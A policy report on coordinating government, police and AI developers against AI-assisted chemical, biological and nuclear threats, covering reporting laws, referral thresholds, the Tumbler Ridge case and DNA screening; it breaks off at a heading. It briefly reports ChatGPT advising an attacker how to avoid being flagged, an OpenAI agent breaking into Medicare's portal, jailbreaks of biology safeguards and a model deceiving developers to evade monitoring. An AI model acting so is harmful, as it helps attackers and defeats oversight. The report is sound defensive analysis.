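# Coordinating government responses to AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear misuse

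## What an AI-related chemical, biological or nuclear emergency is, and who would respond

A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) emergency is one in which a toxic chemical, a disease-causing organism or its poison, radioactive material or a nuclear explosion harms or threatens people. Accidents and natural outbreaks can cause such emergencies, but this report focuses on deliberate attacks, particularly those prepared with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An AI system is *implicated* in a CBRN threat if it gave, or could readily give, material help towards it. This includes a model that anyone could use this way today, even if nobody has yet done so.

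Governments have planned for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) emergencies for decades. Most of those plans date from before a private company might hold a record of a suspect's questions and be able to switch off the tool that answered them. That company, the *developer*, trains an AI model and usually also runs it for users. Its most capable models are called *frontier models*, and *safeguards* are the measures that stop them from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. When a threat appears, the developer, the police, the intelligence agencies, the health authorities and the armed forces each hold part of the information and part of the authority. Proposals for connecting them range from a 24-hour telephone line to government officials working inside the company. How much any of these proposals would help depends a good deal on the hazard.

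### How the hazards differ

People near a chemical release usually fall ill within minutes, though some agents take hours to act. Fire and ambulance crews arrive before anyone knows who did it, and they must make their first decisions, such as how far to clear the street, without waiting for evidence from a suspect's phone. An outbreak is slower and much harder to detect. Infected people feel well for days, then visit different doctors with symptoms that could be influenza. Weeks may pass before a laboratory or a health office connects the cases, and even then the cause may remain uncertain. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, notes that a deliberate release of one mosquito-borne virus would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

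People can't see or smell radiation, but a simple instrument detects it at once, so the speed of detection depends on whether anyone thinks to bring one. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, a physicist measured the radiation from an abandoned radiotherapy source about two weeks after it was stolen, and four people died. A nuclear explosion would be obvious immediately, so any useful warning would have to come beforehand, from intelligence or a report of missing material.

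Toxins, the poisons that living things make, have features of both chemical and biological agents. They do not spread from person to person, but doctors may be slow to recognise them. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists a 2008 case in which a man had been in hospital for eight days before anyone found ricin in his Las Vegas hotel room. Ricin also falls under both chemical and biological weapons law. The Indian Express' *NIA files chargesheet in Gujarat Ricin bioterror plot* (2026) mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it, and The BayNet's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty To Mailing Ricin To President Trump In 2020* reports that US prosecutors used the prohibitions on biological weapons against a woman who posted it to the White House in 2020. An emergency plan that gives chemical events to one agency and biological events to another therefore has to specify which agency handles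 ricin.

The materials and skills an attacker needs also differ by hazard. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which states guard closely. A radiological device takes far less skill but still requires a radioactive source. Individuals have made crude ricin at home, but growing or altering a dangerous pathogen takes laboratory skill that people ordinarily build up over years. So far these obstacles have mostly held. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) judges that terrorists have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality since the attacks of September 2001. AI can supply knowledge and troubleshooting but no materials, so most of the worry about it concerns biology, followed by chemistry.

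### What is known of AI's contribution

Some developers set risk thresholds in advance and test new models against them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed the model past CB-1 and short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. Anthropic had written that this judgment was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

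Outsiders have questioned how reliable such judgements are. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the evidence depends on labour-intensive tests. This is awkward because the next version, Mythos 5.2, arrived about two months later. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability.

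Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that ordinary users get Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Safeguards therefore now do more than any lack of ability in the model to keep dangerous help from the public. OpenAI has its own framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), which also notes that no federal law gives any agency broad authority to regulate AI.

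Testing a model is different from testing whether it helps a person get further at a laboratory bench. The best public evidence on the second question comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the frontier models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, as well as the web, while the other 76 had only the web. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference.

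This result offers only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The models it used are now well over a year old, and it did not test trained scientists.

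The users in the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 were trained scientists. Several worked in state-supported or military-linked research, and they reached Claude by evading the company's regional blocks. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that anyone intended harm. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

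No government appears to have publicly attributed a completed CBRN attack to AI help. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* makes the narrower point that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. In a case involving conventional explosives, however, police say that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. The nearest chemical case is disputed. A man in North Carolina alleges in a lawsuit that his wife planned to poison him with ChatGPT's advice, and that he found a handwritten note of doses with a reminder to clear the conversations. He says he found the note months after his illness. Prosecutors charged his wife but dropped the case in April 2026 for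 insufficient evidence, according to the Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*.

### Who holds which information and powers

Emergency planners divide the work into *crisis management*, which is stopping and investigating an attack, and *consequence management*, which is protecting and treating the people it affects. An AI developer's records may help with both, since a conversation that police use to identify a suspect may also help doctors decide which poison to test for. The table shows the usual division, though details vary by country.

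| Holder | What it knows | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations and account details, where it keeps them; how its safeguards work | Ban accounts, tighten refusals, withdraw a model it runs | Powers of search and arrest; sight of what a user does offline |
| Police and prosecutors | Witness accounts, seized devices, criminal records | Search, question, arrest and charge | Deep knowledge of AI models or of pathogens |
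| Intelligence agencies | Classified knowledge of hostile groups and state weapons programmes | Collect information abroad, warn other agencies | Freedom to share what they know |
| Health agencies and laboratories | Patient reports, test results, expertise in disease and poisons | Identify the cause, trace contacts, distribute medicines | Sight of suspects and of AI records |
| Nuclear and radiation agencies | Records of radioactive material, expertise in weapons and radiation | Find, identify and secure a source | Sight of suspects and of AI records |
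| Armed forces | Military knowledge of CBRN weapons | Send specialist units to detect, decontaminate and make safe | At home, general authority to act without a civilian request |
| AI testing bodies and regulators | Results of tests on models | Advise, and in some countries order changes | Staff who respond to emergencies |

In the United States the testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

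The developer's row needs the most qualification. The developer may have no records, because some business customers buy a service under which it keeps no content. In one of the biological cases in Anthropic's report, a platform for life scientists used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Bans don't always hold either, and the operator of that platform returned within days under new identities. The number of bans is another difficulty. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year, for violations of every kind, and only a tiny share of them could interest a CBRN specialist. A developer also has milder options than a ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

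Companies outside the AI industry also hold relevant information. Firms that make synthetic DNA, for example, know who ordered which sequence. The Congressional Research Service reports that a White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. The policy places duties on those suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. An AI company may therefore have a record of an alarming conversation, and a DNA supplier a record of an alarming order, without either having a reason to contact the other.

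Police have already received information from AI developers in cases of threatened conventional violence. In September 2026, an AI company told the FBI about a user's violent threats, and the FBI told Hungarian police, who traced a 16-year-old boy and seized his phone and computer, according to Világgazdaság's *Lekapcsoltak az FBI jelzése után egy 16 éves magyar fiút* (2026). That November, information from the FBI and Anthropic led to the arrest of a student in Lahore over an alleged plot to bomb his college. Police recovered a laptop containing the conversations but no explosives, according to Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026). In a Sydney case, Interpol flagged a man's chats with Claude about a shooting, as Singh reported in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans with AI chatbot* (2026).

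As far as the published accounts show, police handled these cases from start to finish. A poison or a pathogen brings in more agencies even when no AI is involved. Two FBI field offices, the Secret Service, the Postal Inspection Service and prosecutors from two federal districts all worked on the 2020 ricin letters, according to The BayNet. In the Indian ricin case, a state police unit made the arrests in November 2025 and national investigators took over two months later, The Indian Express reported. An AI developer would join a group of agencies that already have trouble keeping each other informed.

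### Four test cases

The following cases are invented. Each puts the first important fact in different hands.

In *Case 1, the flagged account*, a developer's monitoring flags a user whose questions are each plausible as research but, over three weeks, look like progress towards making a toxin. The user has threatened nobody. The developer has an email address, a payment card and an internet address, any of which may be false. An innocent explanation is quite likely, since medical research can involve toxins. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. The developer can close the account in seconds, but doing so may alert the user before the police know about the case.

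*Case 2, the broken safeguard.* On a Friday evening, an outside researcher reports a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the biology safeguards of a widely used model. There is no victim and no suspect. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that works universally against ChatGPT's biology safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only the developer can fix the flaw, and it may be unable to tell whether a hostile group has already used the jailbreak or whether the same wording works on a competitor's model.

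*Case 3, the unexplained illness.* Over four days, eleven people in one city go to three hospitals with the same symptoms, and no test explains them. Police searching a suspect's home find a phone with an AI app whose conversations have been deleted. The app's developer may still have copies. These could help doctors identify the substance and give detectives evidence that will stand up in court, but they may also be unrelated to the illness.

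*Case 4, the open-weight model.* A supplier reports a strange order, and the police who visit the buyer find notes about a toxin and a computer running an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Someone has removed its safeguards. There is no account to close and no company log to request. The developer is in another country and cannot withdraw the copy, but its engineers could tell investigators what the model can do. Users can also switch from one kind of model to another. The platform in Anthropic's report, for example, used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. A plan that covers only models running on developers' own computers would miss anyone who switched to a downloaded one.

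## When an AI system counts as implicated, and who must be told

An AI system is implicated in all four test cases, but in different ways. "Implicated" can refer to a capability finding, a safeguard failure, suspicious use or a linked event. These differences determine who finds out first and whether anyone has a duty to tell others.

A *capability finding* is a test result showing that a model could give material help towards a CBRN weapon. It rests on test scores, expert judgement and occasionally a trial with volunteers, such as the one Hong and colleagues ran. The developer usually sees it first, often before release, and a testing body such as CAISI may see it next. A model can be implicated in this sense even when nobody is in danger. Claude Mythos 5.1 is implicated because Anthropic placed it past CB-1, and it will remain so for as long as anyone runs it. An emergency response triggered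 by a capability finding would therefore have no end point.

A *safeguard failure* means that someone has found a way past the model's protections. The evidence is usually a conversation that others can reproduce, so it is easy to check. An outside researcher may find the flaw first, as in Case 2, but so may a hostile user, who has strong reason not to report it. A working jailbreak does not show whether anyone has misused the model.

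*Suspicious use* means that a particular person appears to be seeking help. The evidence is that person's conversations and account details, and the main difficulty is judging intent. The developer sees this evidence first and may be the only one to see it, but nobody sees it if the person runs an open-weight model at home.

A *linked event* is one in which investigators discover the AI use only after the event has happened. Police or doctors learn of the event first, and the developer may be the last to hear. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024 has reviewed a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers used AI as an assistant. Those attacks killed more than 70 people. The examples given are bombings and a stabbing, not CBRN attacks. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and misdates one of the attacks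 by a month, so the details need some caution. Even a perfect list would not show whether the AI made any difference, since an attacker may have asked a chatbot for something a search engine would also have found.

### What the law requires developers to report

Three US states have passed laws on reporting by frontier developers: State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and all three use the same trigger, a "critical safety incident". That term covers four things:

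- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

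Only the last of these can occur without harm, and it concerns what the model does, not what a user does. A CBRN attack would normally come under the second. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon is one listed route to such harm. Information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. On the natural reading, a developer whose model helped someone fatally poison five people would have nothing to report. The wording leaves some room for a lawyer to argue that five deaths are enough if the underlying risk was larger.

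The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for harm. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. An AI system malfunction that leads to one death, even indirectly, can be enough. The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific time limits.

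The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives the proposed deadlines. Members of Congress have since proposed stronger bills, some with emergency powers, but none had become law by early December.

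| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one has occurred |
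| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| All three state laws, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | An "appropriate" authority, such as the police | Critical safety incident | 24 hours |
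| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 10 for a death |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | Critical safety incident, with no harm needed | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |

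The 24-hour rule shortens the reporting deadline when danger is imminent, but it applies only if the developer already has a critical safety incident to report, so it would not necessarily catch an attack in preparation. The developer must also work out which authority is appropriate, a step that a single point of contact would remove. Summaries of these laws tend to make them sound broader than they are. Capitol News Illinois, for instance, described the Illinois duty as covering incidents that could cause harm, but the enacted definition mostly requires harm that has already happened.

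Capability findings reach governments by a different route. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of their models. The state laws therefore deal fairly well with what a model can do, and with a disaster after it has happened. They do not require a developer to report a suspicious user, or a broken safeguard that has hurt nobody, even though there may still be time to prevent an attack in those cases.

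The federal draft might cover a broken safeguard because it drops the requirement of harm, though that would depend on the final definition. Neither the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison nor the summary from Trahan's office lists a duty to report suspicious users. Canada's Bill C-34 comes closer to such a duty. It would require chatbot companies to have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill was not yet law in September, and a crisis protocol need not include a call to the police.

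### What developers tell the police voluntarily

Companies have no legal duty to report a user, so each decides for itself. OpenAI has published more about its standard than most. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may refer" a case to the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Under its later and firmer statement, *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Automated systems pick out conversations, staff assess the serious ones against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. A user can meet the newer criteria without mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack.

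OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post of 30 October. Bot Mutiny notes in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) that the post gives no breakdown, and Rijo adds in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that there is no baseline for comparison. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 200 is a lot, how many referrals led to further action, or whether any concerned a toxin or a pathogen.

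At least one referral led to a court case. A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which told investigators in Palm Beach, Florida. A court gave the man eight years' probation, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the German newspaper Bild. An imminence standard suits a case like this, with a named victim and an explicit threat, much better than it suits CBRN preparation, which may take months and involve no threat to anyone in particular.

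In September 2026 OpenAI promised to publish cases of unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and other model misbehaviour even if nobody came to harm, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. That trigger is wider than those in the state laws, but it concerns models that go wrong by themselves, which is a different problem from a model answering a user who has jailbroken it.

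### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, the German broadcaster DW reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 people injured.

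OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months earlier. Its abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), and the company had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

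It is disputed how close a call this was. British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company ignored its own human reviewers' advice to notify the RCMP, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page about the case by the law firm Edelson, says roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some of them wanted to call the police. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

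The best evidence that the threshold mattered comes from OpenAI. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under the looser criteria it now uses. The detection system had worked and people had read the conversations, so with a lower threshold the police would have heard about the account eight months before the attack. That does not prove they would have prevented it, since they might have visited and found nothing they could act on.

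Despite the ban, the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, citing the magazine Mother Jones, reports that ChatGPT advised her through that account on how to avoid being flagged again. By banning her without telling anyone, OpenAI lost track of her when it had most reason to watch her. The company has since set up direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, Narcity reports, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing its practices in September.

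The word "imminent" is a particular problem for CBRN threats because someone trying to make a toxin might need at least eight months, and an attack that far away is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The state reporting laws would not have filled the gap either, because a shooting isn't a CBRN attack and the final toll of about 33 dead and injured is below the 50 casualties in their definition of catastrophic risk.

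### Counting the false alarms

Reporting much more is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI explained its restraint partly by saying that officers who arrive unannounced could cause a young person "distress", according to a statement to the Globe and Mail that Edelson quotes. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" when the company disclosed that it might report conversations to the police. Even if nobody minded the loss of privacy, the arithmetic would still be a problem.

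Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that a developer has 100 million users in a year and that ten of them are preparing a CBRN attack. An automated filter flags 80% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else, which would be very good performance. It therefore flags 8 planners and about 100,000 innocent people:

10 × 0.8 = 8

99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 12,500 is real. If each flag takes an investigator ten hours to resolve, the police need a million hours to resolve them all, which is a year of full-time work for nearly 600 people.

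If a human reviewer then passes on three-quarters of the flagged planners and 1% of the innocent people, 6 planners and 1,000 others remain. The company could also require a stated target and date. Suppose a third of the remaining planners and 2% of the remaining innocent people meet that test. Alternatively, the company could check the reviewer's list against suspicious orders held by suppliers of DNA or chemicals. Suppose this matches half of the planners and 1% of the innocent people.

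| What the developer reports (invented figures) | Planners reported, out of 10 | Innocent people reported | Chance that a report is real | Investigators' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated flag | 8 | 100,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flags that a reviewer finds worrying | 6 | 1,000 | 1 in 168 | 10,060 |
| Reviewer's list, if there is a stated target and date | 2 | 20 | 1 in 11 | 220 |
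| Reviewer's list, if a supplier also has a suspicious order | 3 | 10 | About 1 in 4 | 130 |

Catching more of the planners hardly improves the odds that a flag is correct. A filter that flagged all ten would still be wrong about 10,000 times for each time it was right, because nearly all the flags come from the large number of innocent users. Cutting the false flags to a tenth would improve the odds roughly tenfold. Requiring a target and date makes the workload manageable but misses four of the six planners the reviewer had found, which is the same problem as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

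The supplier check does better on both counts in this example because it uses evidence from outside the conversation. Its advantage would be smaller in practice, because many of the innocent people who ask detailed questions about toxins are scientists, who also place unusual orders. The two signals would therefore often coincide for harmless reasons. The check also works only if the developer and the supplier compare their records.

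### Triggers agreed in advance

A threshold set during an alarm is likely to reflect the views of whoever is most frightened or most worried about a lawsuit. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues for deciding beforehand which observable facts should trigger which actions. His example is from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat the news as an emergency if there was sustained transmission between people, a trigger that guarded against both overreaction and neglect. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unexpectedly high, and decided against briefing the President immediately.

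Panjabi sees no such discipline for AI and biology. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed on 6 October 2026, leaves companies largely to judge for themselves when a risk has become serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes three triggers, each with an action attached:

- Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. *Action:* independent evaluators test models before release.
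- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. *Action:* biological design tools carry watermarks and tracing.
- There is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. *Action:* DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers screen more widely.

All three of his triggers are signs that knowledge is turning into physical ability, which is where he thinks the remaining barriers are. He deliberately leaves out cases where an AI has only answered a dangerous question. This is a sensible way to avoid many false alarms, because sequence orders and solved laboratory problems are much rarer than alarming conversations.

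The proposal is weaker on the actions. In the Cambodian case, the trigger determined a decision that someone could make that night. Pre-release testing, watermarking and wider screening are standing programmes that take months or years to build, and some of them have to exist before anyone could notice the trigger. Without tracing tools, for example, it would be hard to know that an AI had generated a suspicious sequence. Two of the triggers also need a numerical threshold. Otherwise officials could disagree about whether the inconclusive result of the trial by Hong and colleagues was a warning. Panjabi's method still seems right, but an emergency plan would need triggers that someone can check within hours and a named person who must then act.

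### Applying the definitions to Cases 1 and 2

Case 1, the flagged account, is suspicious use. Nobody has been harmed, so none of the three state laws requires a report. Under a strict imminence standard, the developer would probably close the account and tell no one, since the user has named no target or date. OpenAI's newer criteria don't require a named target or date, but the reviewer would still have to believe that harm might be imminent, and three weeks of patient questions suggest a long project.

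A better trigger for this case would be the user's progress rather than imminent harm. If a user with no apparent scientific role keeps getting past the steps where beginners usually fail, the developer would ask a specialist with security clearance for an opinion. If the specialist is also worried, or a supplier has a matching order, the police would hear about it before the developer closes the account. Many such users will turn out to be doing medical work, as in the captopril example, so the first enquiry should be a discreet check of records rather than a police visit.

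Case 2, the broken safeguard, also falls outside the state laws, because a jailbreak that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident. If the federal draft's definition did cover the jailbreak, the developer would have 15 days to report it, unless the developer judged the danger imminent. Fifteen days is a long time for a flaw that people can share by copying and pasting text.

False alarms are a much smaller problem with jailbreak reports. A second team can try the jailbreak and know within hours whether it works, and a mistaken report takes up an evening of those engineers' time without bringing suspicion on any user. The threshold for reporting a broken CBRN safeguard can therefore be much lower than for reporting a person. Any confirmed jailbreak that works across a widely used model's biology safeguards could justify a call to CAISI the same night, provided that only the few people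 who need the working prompt to test a repair receive it.

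## A single point of contact for AI developers

A developer that calls CAISI the same night may not reach anyone, because CAISI's job is to test models and it is poorly equipped to take emergency calls. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year and says it has no permanent leader. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI, but most people still know it as CAISI.

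Even a developer that wants to report something may send it to the wrong place. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The incident had no CBRN element, but a warning about a toxin could sit unread in a similar inbox over a weekend. A better address would have fixed only part of the problem, because OpenAI chose to wait the month, and it later apologised for finishing its internal investigation before sharing anything.

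### What the contact does

A single point of contact is a named office or person, reachable at all hours, that receives reports and passes them to those who must act. The work has six steps:

1. *Receive.* The office takes the report by telephone or secure message in a format agreed beforehand: what the developer saw, when, what it has already done, and how long it will keep the records.
2. *Authenticate.* The duty officer checks that the caller really works for the developer, for example by ringing back on a number exchanged in advance. Otherwise a hoaxer could send armed police to somebody's door. The developer has to check too, because criminals have obtained user data from technology companies by posing as police with an urgent request.
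3. *Triage.* Somebody who knows the subject decides how urgent the report is and which hazard it concerns.
4. *Route.* The office passes the report to the people who can act on it, who may work in several agencies, and to nobody else.
5. *Acknowledge.* The developer gets a receipt and the name of whoever is now responsible. It also gets an answer to its most pressing question, which in Case 1 is whether to close the account.
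6. *Follow up.* The office checks that somebody acted and tells the developer what became of the report. Without this step, the developer never learns which of its alarms were false.

Receiving and authenticating reports requires little more than a telephone and a procedure. Triage costs much more because it requires specialists with security clearances who are willing to be on call.

A hotline covers the first step and perhaps some of the triage, but the caller may still have to phone other agencies. A fusion centre is a standing body in which several agencies, and sometimes companies, combine and analyse threat information. It might notice that two developers had flagged the same person in the same month, but that kind of analysis can take weeks and doesn't have to be done overnight. A lead agency directs or coordinates the response, or a defined part of it. The single point of contact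 has no such authority, so it can tell the FBI and a health department about Case 1 but can't order either to act. One office could do several of these jobs, and some proposals combine them, so it is easy to assume that a government with a hotline also has the rest.

### The FBI coordinators and the DNA industry

The closest working model serves companies that make synthetic DNA. Each of the FBI's more than fifty field offices has a weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator, an agent whose job includes getting to know local laboratories, companies and emergency services before anything goes wrong. US guidance tells DNA suppliers to call the coordinator at the nearest field office about an order they can't explain. The coordinator can start enquiries locally and bring in specialists from headquarters.

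The FBI built relationships with universities and industry before the government had written guidance for DNA suppliers. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes a meeting that the bureau organised to open lines of communication between the three groups. The industry began to regulate itself in 2009, and federal guidance followed. A later version from the US health department (HHS, 2023) recommends baseline standards for screening, including ways to catch sequences designed to evade lists of dangerous organisms and toxins.

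A supplier's software first compares each order with known sequences of concern. If something matches, staff check who the customer is, where they work and why they want the sequence. Most matches should be resolved at this step. Under a 2024 federal framework, suppliers could also set aside matches that posed no known risk, according to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University. Orders that still looked suspicious went to the FBI, as the forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* explains. A supplier can hold the order while it waits for an answer.

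The White House replaced that framework with the certified-supplier policy of 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the changes. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers still report concerns they can't resolve, and the verified screeners will now also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will standardise the timelines and procedures, and the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

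The FBI may therefore receive reports of very different quality from suppliers and screeners. A supplier's report arrives after someone has looked at the customer, while a screener's flag may arrive before anyone has. If screeners forward every match, the FBI will receive flags on many vaccine laboratories, and false alarms will be as serious a problem as they are for flagged conversations. Much depends on the procedures NIST writes. The main industry consortium has its own screening protocol, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is not yet clear how the consortium will incorporate the new policy into that protocol.

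The policy also doesn't cover some of the most likely suspects, because a privately funded company or a person working at home can still buy from a supplier outside the scheme. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier, and there are bills in both chambers.

An AI developer could already call the same coordinators, and probably should if it has a named suspect. But the arrangement suits AI developers less well than DNA suppliers. A DNA order comes with a delivery address and a product that the supplier can withhold, whereas a model has usually answered many questions by the time its developer notices a pattern. The "nearest field office" rule also works badly because so many frontier developers are in or around San Francisco that one office would receive reports about users all over the world. The coordinators are experts in weapons and investigations, so somebody else would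 need to assess a report of a jailbreak.

### From a hotline to a two-way channel

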